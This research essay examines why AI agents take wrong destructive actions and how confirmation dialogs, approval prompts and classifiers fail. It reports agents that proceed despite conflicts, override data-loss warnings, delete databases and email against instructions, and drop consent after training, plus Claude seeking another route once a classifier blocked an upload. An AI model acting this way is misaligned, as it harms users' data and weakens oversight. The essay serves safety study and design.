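Suppose the shop manager tells an agent to delete the project on the screen, "Catalogue 2026", but the screen shows "Catalogue 2027". The agent should stop and report the difference. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do so, using a benchmark called ConflictGUI.

Some of its instructions contradict themselves, such as telling the agent to click the delete button in order to save a file. Others don't match the screen, such as one to click the red button when every button is blue. In both cases, the agent succeeds only if it ends the task and reports a failure. The researchers generated the instructions with AI models, and people checked them.

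GPT-5 completed 76 per cent of ordinary instructions correctly, but stopped for only 4 per cent of those that contradicted themselves and 1 per cent of those that didn't match the screen. In about three-quarters of the conflicts, it carried out the kind of action that the original, sensible instruction had called for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, stopping for 31 per cent of the self-contradictory instructions and 12 per cent of those that didn't match the screen.

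Some agents acted without mentioning the problem. Others described the conflict in their reasoning and then clicked anyway, much as Gemini did with the odd request in the calendar.

Instructing GPT-5 to check for conflicts before acting raised its success to 51 and 48 per cent, and it still completed as many ordinary tasks as before. This was a much better trade-off than the structured instruction produced for permissions, probably because a conflict is easier to define than a necessary permission, which left the agent less room to be overcautious.

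Huang and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly. They compared the numbers inside a model as it processed sensible and contradictory instructions, and found a pattern that distinguished the two. They also found a pattern associated with stopping. While the agent works, their program adds the stopping pattern only if it detects a conflict:

h′ = h + mαv

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the stopping pattern, and α is its strength. The value of m is 1 if the current state resembles a conflict closely enough, and 0 otherwise.

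This, together with an instruction to check, raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success from 9 to 84 per cent on self-contradictory instructions and from 7 to 71 per cent on those that didn't match the screen. Its success on ordinary tasks fell by only one percentage point. When the researchers added the stopping pattern all the time instead of conditionally, another model's success on ordinary tasks fell from 77 to 29 per cent. The method requires access to a model's internal state, so a company that rents GPT-5 or Claude over the internet can't use it.

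Most of these tests used a single screen, but a deletion dialog usually appears several steps into a task. In a small trial with 50 conflicts that arose partway through a task, Qwen3-VL-8B stopped for 2 per cent of them. It stopped for 12 per cent when given the instruction to check, and for 36 per cent with the full method.

### Copying a name into a box

Typing an item's name can protect people because it makes them look at the name. An agent's model receives the name as soon as the program passes on the dialog, and entering it takes one or two more actions. Delay and tedium also protected people in the experiments with false publishers and unwanted permissions, but typing a name doesn't have to slow an agent down or tempt it to give up.

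The box can still catch an error if the agent fills it from the user's instructions. Suppose the manager's agent has opened "Catalogue 2027" by mistake. If it types "Catalogue 2026", the project she asked it to delete, the names don't match and the button stays inactive. But the dialog displays the required name just above the box, so an agent that treats the inactive button as an obstacle can copy "Catalogue 2027" and delete the wrong project.

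Command-line tools have a similar weakness. Older versions of Prisma's database management software stopped certain commands with a warning when nobody was there to answer. Prisma's Will Madden (2026) points out in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the error message named the option for overriding the warning, `--accept-data-loss`. He argues that an agent trying to finish its task follows the message. In one case he cites, an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables.

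Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma, and he describes incidents without giving rates. No published experiment seems to have measured how often agents type the name of the wrong item and go ahead, or whether typing a name prevents more wrong deletions than clicking a plain button. The ConflictGUI results are some reason for pessimism, since most of the agents continued when the instruction and the screen plainly disagreed. That evidence is inconclusive, because none of the agents had to type a name for the software to check.

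A useful experiment would give agents dialogs that sometimes name the wrong project. Some agents would confirm with a click, some would type a name shown in the dialog, and others would type the name without the dialog showing it. The last design might work best, because the agent would have to get the name from its instructions or go back and look it up. It would fail if the agent copied the name from the page behind the dialog.

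In Prisma's newer design, according to Madden, the `db update` command won't destroy data when no person is present, and it lists every operation that would. An agent can override this, but only for the operations in the current plan. The agent can still approve the wrong plan, but it can no longer approve losses that nobody has listed. An earlier version, 6.15, was stricter with the most destructive commands, which it blocked for any agent it detected until a human consented.

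### The wrong database

Many agent errors look like human slips but may have different causes. In a description slip, a person does the right thing to the wrong object, as when a jogger threw his shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket.

In a similar case on 28 July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wiped the entire database of a developer's personal website within ten minutes, according to the developer's Reddit post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the start of that post. The developer had given the agent access to the live data.

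While repairing the database's structure with Prisma, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of that structure. For this, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the losses included nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with users and reviews. Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from old instructions that omitted two of them. The agent noticed the damage a few minutes later and told the developer that it was to blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

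The agent's error resembles a description slip in that the field for a shadow database accepts any database address, and database addresses look much alike.

But the accounts don't establish why the agent used that address. It may have confused two databases, or not considered that Prisma would empty the one it supplied. The second error would be a mistake, and a clearer label on the live database wouldn't have prevented it. The PocketOS agent's explanation also described a mistake.

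The incident is weak evidence that agents ignore warnings, because this agent apparently received none. Madden explains that Prisma emptied the shadow database on every run without asking. The documentation warned against using the same address for both databases, but the command's name makes it sound like a harmless comparison. The command had no mark showing that it was destructive, and a hurried human developer could have made the same error. Prisma has since removed the shadow database from its newest version.

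An agent's own label for its error isn't reliable either. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent apologised for a "typo", which would be a slip. But the report also says the agent had taken the developer's home folder for a temporary backup, so the deletion was a mistake, caused by a false belief about what the folder contained.

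### An outdated screen

People sometimes click where a button used to be because an advertisement loads and pushes the page down just as they are about to click. Agents make this error too, and the page has more time to change because they take much longer between seeing it and clicking.

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's response into four events: the screen changes, the agent receives a picture of it, the agent commits to an action, and the application receives that action. An agent can miss a change or act on an old picture when a newer one is available. It can also choose correctly but have the screen change before its click arrives, or respond too late.

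In one test, a banner appeared two seconds after the page and moved the button the agent was supposed to click. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, was still working from the first screenshot and missed the button in all 100 trials. When the researchers' program updated the position just before the click, without running the model again, the agent hit the button in all 100.

In a test where agents had to click a balloon, they always hit it when the screen paused until they acted, which showed that they understood the task. When the balloon drifted at eight pixels a second, they always missed, even though their clicks arrived before the deadline.

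Suppose the manager's agent takes a screenshot of a list of projects and chooses the "Delete" button beside "Catalogue 2026". Before it clicks, a colleague creates a new project, which appears at the top and pushes every row down by one. The click lands on the "Delete" button for the project that used to be one row higher. The agent's intention and choice were both right for the screen it had seen, so this is close to a slip. It happens because an ordinary agent receives nothing new until its next screenshot, not because of inattention. A person normally keeps looking at the screen while deciding.

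Chen and Wang found that running the model again on a fresh screenshot can make things worse if the target, a balloon in their tests, keeps moving, because the second decision is also out of date. Rerunning the model succeeded in 99 of 100 trials when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still. Delete buttons rarely keep moving, and deletions seldom have a deadline of a few seconds, so running the model a second time should usually be enough.

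A confirmation dialog gives an agent a chance to catch a mistake. If the agent clicks on the wrong row, the dialog shows it the wrong project's name before anything happens. It is less certain that the agent will act on the mismatch, since agents rarely stopped in ConflictGUI.

### A forgotten instruction

An agent can lose an instruction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had begun deleting her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval before acting.

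Yue said her inbox was too large for the agent's working memory. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process, the software may replace the earlier part with a summary. She said the summary in her case left out her instruction to wait.

As in the human lapse, other material took up limited memory and an important step was lost. The office manager might remember the contracts if she saw them in the folder, but seeing the emails couldn't remind the agent, because its instruction was no longer in the text its model received. Only the software could restore the instruction, by supplying it again. Software can prevent this lapse more reliably than people can, by keeping such instructions outside the part of the conversation it summarises.

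Agents can also break rules that are still available to them. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder of PocketOS says that the agent later listed the safety rules it had violated, so it evidently still had access to them. Repeating the rules wouldn't have helped much, but using a token without permission to delete databases would have.

Agents can also make mistakes by relying too much on their record of earlier steps. In one of D-GARA's tests, an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the term. Its record still included the typing, but the search box now held different text. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the model's reliance on this history. A person returning to the page would probably notice the wrong text, though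 someone in a hurry might not.

An outdated record could be more harmful when an agent is deleting files. An agent whose history includes "copied the contracts" may go on to delete the original folder, even if a crash interrupted the copying. Before deleting the folder, an agent or a person should check that the copies exist.

### A misplaced click

People usually misclick because they move too fast or reach for where the button is in another program. An agent that works from screenshots has to turn a picture into exact coordinates, and it can get them wrong each time.

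Chen and colleagues measured how well agents locate controls by comparing their performance with coordinates from the app's code and with screenshots alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 80 per cent of tasks with the coordinates and 45 per cent without them. It often chose the right control but gave an inexact position for it. AgentCPM-GUI, which was specially trained to operate phones, fell only from 60 to 57 per cent.

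Generous space around the delete button should therefore help such agents, as should the text description of the screen, which spares them the aiming.

Noticing a misplaced click is a separate skill. When Gan and colleagues deliberately moved clicks away from their targets, people recovered completely. Task completion rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each fell by about four percentage points, less than they did with pop-ups. Training with displaced clicks raised GUI-Owl-7B's success rate from 59 to 67 per cent, so this weakness seems easier to correct through training than most.

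The agents could recover from these disturbances because the researchers made sure that every task could still be finished. If a displaced click opened the wrong page, the agent could go back. But a stray click on "Delete permanently" may be impossible to undo, so even an agent that recovers well from stray clicks needs a confirmation dialog or a recovery period after clicking it.

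## Fatigue in agents and in the people who approve their actions

People stop reading dialogs that keep appearing without consequence, but it isn't obvious that an agent would. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which tests how language models handle rare faults, bases its hypothesis on studies of people whose vigilance declines during long periods of monitoring. But it notes that this decline depends on human attention and physiology, and has no obvious counterpart in a language model.

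Habituation doesn't require a brain. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) describes it in a simple electronic circuit whose output weakens under repeated pulses. But to habituate to dialogs, an agent must carry something over from one to the next. A language model normally stays fixed while people use it, so earlier dialogs can affect an agent only through its training, the record of the current session, or notes it saves for later sessions.

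### Training that rewards finished tasks

Many developers train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on a recent computer-use agent, describes rewards for completing the whole task. If every dialog in training concerns an action the task requires, clicking OK always helps to earn the reward, and checking the dialog first adds nothing. Research on people suggests that such an agent would learn to click through. It also suggests that the agent would read more carefully if some dialogs concerned wrong actions and it lost its reward by accepting them, since people read more carefully when they could lose money.

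Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, measured something close to this. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to serve simulated shop customers, and rewarded it if the shop's database was correct at the end. They tested what the agent did when a customer said "yes" to a change but the agent received only "[inaudible]". Before training, it asked again 74 per cent of the time and went ahead 18 per cent. After training with customers it could always hear, it went ahead 78 per cent of the time.

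Over the same training, the agent's success with customers it could hear rose from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent, so a developer looking only at that score would have seen an improvement. The reward depended on the database and not on whether the agent had waited for consent, so the agent had no reason to keep asking.

This result comes from one small model in a conversation, so it doesn't show that large commercial agents learn to dismiss deletion dialogs. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 90 computer tasks that gave them a reason to stop or reconsider. On average, the models showed a bias towards pursuing the goal anyway in 80.8 per cent of cases. That fits the training explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of training.

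Unlike habituation, a habit learned this way also wouldn't weaken after a break, so developers would have to change the training to correct it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) recommends rewards that depend on how the agent reached the result and whether it could recover from mistakes.

### Repetition within one session

People pay less attention to a warning by the second time they see it, but their attention drops more slowly if the warning's appearance keeps changing. An agent might show a similar decline by repeating what it did before, because language models tend to continue patterns in their input, including the record of the agent's earlier steps.

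Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents treat their own earlier responses as examples to copy. As a session grew longer, the models drew more heavily on those responses, while the weight they gave to the user's inputs stayed about the same. Periodically clearing most of the record raised GPT-4o-mini's average score on eight kinds of task from 64.6 to 71.1, even though the model lost information. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports a similar tendency to reinforce earlier choices in web research and mathematics, but leaves coding agents to future work. If an agent has answered forty dialogs with "OK", that may be its most likely answer to the next one, whatever the dialog contains.

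Agents obey some rules less often as a session goes on. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models eight formatting rules near the start of a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of trials at the fifth turn and 33 per cent at the sixteenth, but it always included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B rarely broke any of the rules.

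If a ban on deleting without permission weakens in the same way, an agent could follow it for an hour and then start deleting without asking. But failures rose with the amount of text in the session, while the number of turns made a negligible difference. A long session might weaken the ban just as much without any dialogs, and habituation could not explain that.

### Memory carried between sessions

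People's attention to warnings recovers only partly overnight, and people who get used to dismissing one window also tend to dismiss others that look like it. Some agents save short notes on how they completed a task and retrieve them for similar tasks later. These notes could carry a habit of dismissing warnings between sessions more reliably than human memory does, because they don't fade.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. On one test for browser agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17 per cent of the harmful requests without notes and 23 per cent with them. GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent. All seven models became less safe, and retrieving more notes made GPT-4o even less safe.

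The researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. Claude's figure returned to 17 per cent and GPT-4o's to 38 per cent, so the content of the notes rather than their length caused the change. The notes mostly described how to get things done, not when to stop. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

Unlike people returning from a break, the agents didn't recover over time. The change can also come suddenly, rather than gradually as with habituation. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a customer-service agent behaved safely for about fifty rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 its safety had dropped sharply, apparently because of that one rewarded exception.

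These experiments measured unsafe behaviour in general, not whether an agent notices a wrong name in a dialog. An agent might well save the advice "click OK when the dialog appears", but nobody seems to have measured how that note would affect its behaviour.

### An experiment that would decide it

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether agents habituate to confirmation dialogs. Such an experiment could borrow its design from the human studies. An agent would delete the old projects on a list, and each deletion would open a dialog. One dialog would name a project that wasn't on the list, so the agent should press Cancel. In different runs, this dialog would come after 1, 20 or 100 ordinary ones.

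If agents cancelled less often after more dialogs, the researchers would still need to find out why. In some runs, they could replace the ordinary dialogs with the same amount of unrelated text, to separate the effect of repetition from that of length. In others, they could clear the session's record just before the wrong dialog, keeping only the task and the list, which is the closest equivalent to a rest for an agent. They could also change the dialog's appearance. The result would resemble habituation if cancellations fell with repeated dialogs, fell much less with unrelated text, and recovered after the record was cleared.

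With 200 runs in each condition, the standard error of a difference would be at most 5 percentage points, so a decline as large as the 32 points that people showed on their phones would be easy to detect.

Researchers could use the same wrong dialog to test the other explanations. They could show it at the start of a new session, with or without notes from a hundred earlier deletions. They could also train two copies of a model, one on dialogs that are always right and one on dialogs that are sometimes wrong, and compare how often each cancels.

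### When the agent asks its user

Many products show the user an approval prompt, a request for permission, before an agent acts. The model generates a command, and the program running the agent holds it until the user allows or refuses it. In the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex, the user can approve one action or grant broader permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also let the user change the details of an action before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

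The program that runs an agent decides when to ask the user for approval, whether or not the website or service has its own confirmation dialog. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced a new setting for the company's coding agent in March 2026, says that the agent at the time asked by default before every file write and terminal command. A long task could therefore produce dozens of prompts, most of them about routine work.

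In auto mode, a separate AI model called a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it doesn't review file reads, file searches or edits inside the project's folder. It reviews most other actions, including terminal commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

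### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic earlier reported 93 per cent but doesn't explain the difference, so the two figures are weak evidence of a trend. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro*, report that the command-line version of Amazon's coding agent requested approval for 15.8 per cent of its actions in one week, and that users approved 97.1 per cent of those requests.

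A rate this high doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests may deserve approval. The rate depends on three things:

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + bm

Here b is the share of requests that are bad, meaning that the user should refuse them, f is the share of good requests that the user refuses by mistake, and m is the share of bad requests that the user approves by mistake. Suppose that 3 per cent of requests are bad. A perfect reviewer approves 97.0 per cent of all requests. A reviewer who approves every bad request and refuses 3 per cent of the good ones approves 97.1 per cent. The two approval rates are nearly identical, even though the second reviewer catches no bad requests.

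People may also approve an action because they like the idea, even if the agent shouldn't have proposed it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people to supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. The 34 who had to approve or reject every action evidently distinguished between requests, since 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

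Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than single commands. But people may also reject a harmless plan because they want the work done differently. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and that developers shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

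Planting a bad request gives much better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This resembles habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the number of prompts at random. Testers who approved quickly may have reached the fiftieth prompt more often, which would exaggerate the decline. The testers also had no work of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces manual approval, but 13.6 per cent is still very low despite these limitations.

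People are better at spotting dangerous commands when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on 409,000 decisions from an online game in which about 34 per cent of the commands were threats. Players missed about one threat in three overall, but only 11.7 per cent of the obviously destructive commands. They knew they were being tested, whereas a developer may approve commands all week without seeing a dangerous one.

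As users gain experience, many turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. At Kiro the figure is 13.4 per cent. Approval rates exclude these users' unreviewed actions, so they don't measure how much of an agent's work anyone has checked.

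### People supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An approval prompt makes the user a supervisor, who may notice different things from someone doing the task. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at CHI 2026) compared agents, people, and people supervising an agent on 16 dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Each pattern appeared on its own mock shopping, social media or video site.

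The researchers first tested six agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each avoided 10 of the 16 patterns. OpenAI's Operator, an agent built to use websites, avoided 11 and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The agents often avoided a pattern without mentioning it in their reasoning, for example by picking the first suitable product. They also sometimes noticed a problem and carried on, as when Claude saw a duplicate item in its shopping cart and proceeded to checkout. The agents in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* similarly granted odd permissions to continue their tasks.

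Next, 22 people did eight tasks alone and eight while watching recordings of Operator. They could pause or skip a recording to reject what Operator did. Averaged over the 16 patterns, they avoided 72 per cent of the manipulations when working alone and 85 per cent when supervising. They did better with Operator on ten patterns, equally well on four and worse on two.

Most of the remaining failures involved the five patterns on which Operator had stopped to ask.

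| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked to share data | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the other 11 patterns | 90% | 98% |

On those five patterns, supervisors avoided the manipulation only 54 per cent of the time on average. Much of the benefit of supervision may therefore have come from Operator, which did well on the other 11 patterns without help. Only about ten people did each task in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

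Supervisors also reported seeing no dark pattern after 66 per cent of tasks, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had chosen and missed what was around it. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had made a choice, and eight described switching between its written plan and the screen. Tang and colleagues attribute people's errors mainly to habits and quick judgements, and the agents' errors to putting the task first. The agents were older models, and eight tasks are too few to show how supervision changes over months.

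### Asking less often

Fewer prompts should leave people more attention for each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) calculates that sending a reviewer more actions can make an agent less safe, because every request tires the reviewer. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not an experiment with people.

Actions that are easy to reverse are good candidates for skipping the prompt. Claude Code doesn't ask about edits inside a project because version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, usually lets developers review and undo them. But version control can't restore changes that nobody has recorded. So before a command that could discard such changes, auto mode gives the classifier the project's current status.

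Users can also approve actions in advance by writing rules, though they may write very broad ones for convenience. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed some terminal commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode sets aside the broadest rules so that they can't bypass the classifier.

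Yan tested whether rules protect people without a software background. The 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assistant's task. Some participants decided on every action, some decided only on the ten that an AI model referred to them, and some wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but after statistical adjustment, the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who wrote rules than among those who decided on every action.

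The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. Of the 29 people asked about permanently deleting the timesheet, 17 agreed. It is unclear why the people who wrote rules approved more than the others did. The session had only 18 actions, too few to show whether fewer prompts help someone who would otherwise see hundreds. The rules also did not clearly save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

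### Showing what will be lost

Approval prompts often show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. One prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run any code in that file.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested prompts that explain the consequence of an action. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals of some invoices, but the agent puts the full invoices into a file and asks to send it. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the user has to know what happened earlier to see the problem. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests.

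| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's restriction and full log | 33% | 88% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33.2 seconds |

The extra information clearly helped. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, the result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the full log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

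The better prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the short one, and people found it considerably more demanding. That adds about 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 prompts, so a full preview makes most sense for the few actions that can do serious damage. The experiment may also overstate the benefit at work, because half of its requests were unsafe, a much higher share than people see on the job.

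The same idea applies to deletion, though none of the requests in the invoice example involved it. A prompt to delete the shop manager's "Catalogue 2027" could list what would disappear, as the corrected dialog did. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user can recover from the action. The user could reasonably answer quickly if the catalogue were recoverable for 30 days, but would need to take more care if the deletion were permanent.

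A wrong preview can mislead people, so Hossain and colleagues built theirs from a record of what the agent did rather than from the agent's own account. In a separate test, their software still missed about 11 per cent of the violations, and the user would have received no warning about those. The Singapore Consensus also describes work at Google DeepMind in which researchers expect attackers to write harmless-looking summaries to win approval.

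### Letting a separate check decide what reaches the user

A classifier can review every action without taking the user's time or depending on their attention. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. The classifier's rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. This is some evidence that an AI reviewer does not necessarily habituate, at least when it judges each action separately from the agent doing the work.

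It performs less well on errors that agents make while trying to be helpful. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it missed 17 per cent. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example by taking a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite its history. The sample is small, so the true rate could easily be 10 or 25 per cent.

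A more cautious classifier would interrupt people more often. The classifier's quick first check wrongly flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower second check cuts this to 0.4 per cent but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

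An agent may look for another route when an action is blocked. At Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked that attempt too, but each new route is another chance for it to miss something.

Kiro's new setting also approves routine actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, but it asks the user about uncertain cases. Users therefore get fewer but harder questions, which they may not answer well. In Yan's experiment, the AI model referred all seven unwanted actions to the user, and people approved 46 per cent of them. People can still approve an unwanted action when a classifier correctly refers it to them, so the remaining prompts need a good preview. The studies here examined classifiers and previews separately, so the combination seems worth testing.

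*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether its user still catches them. A company could use the results to decide which actions its staff can safely approve and which need a recovery period or a second person. But every planted error takes time to answer, and people who learn that some requests are fake may take the real ones less seriously.
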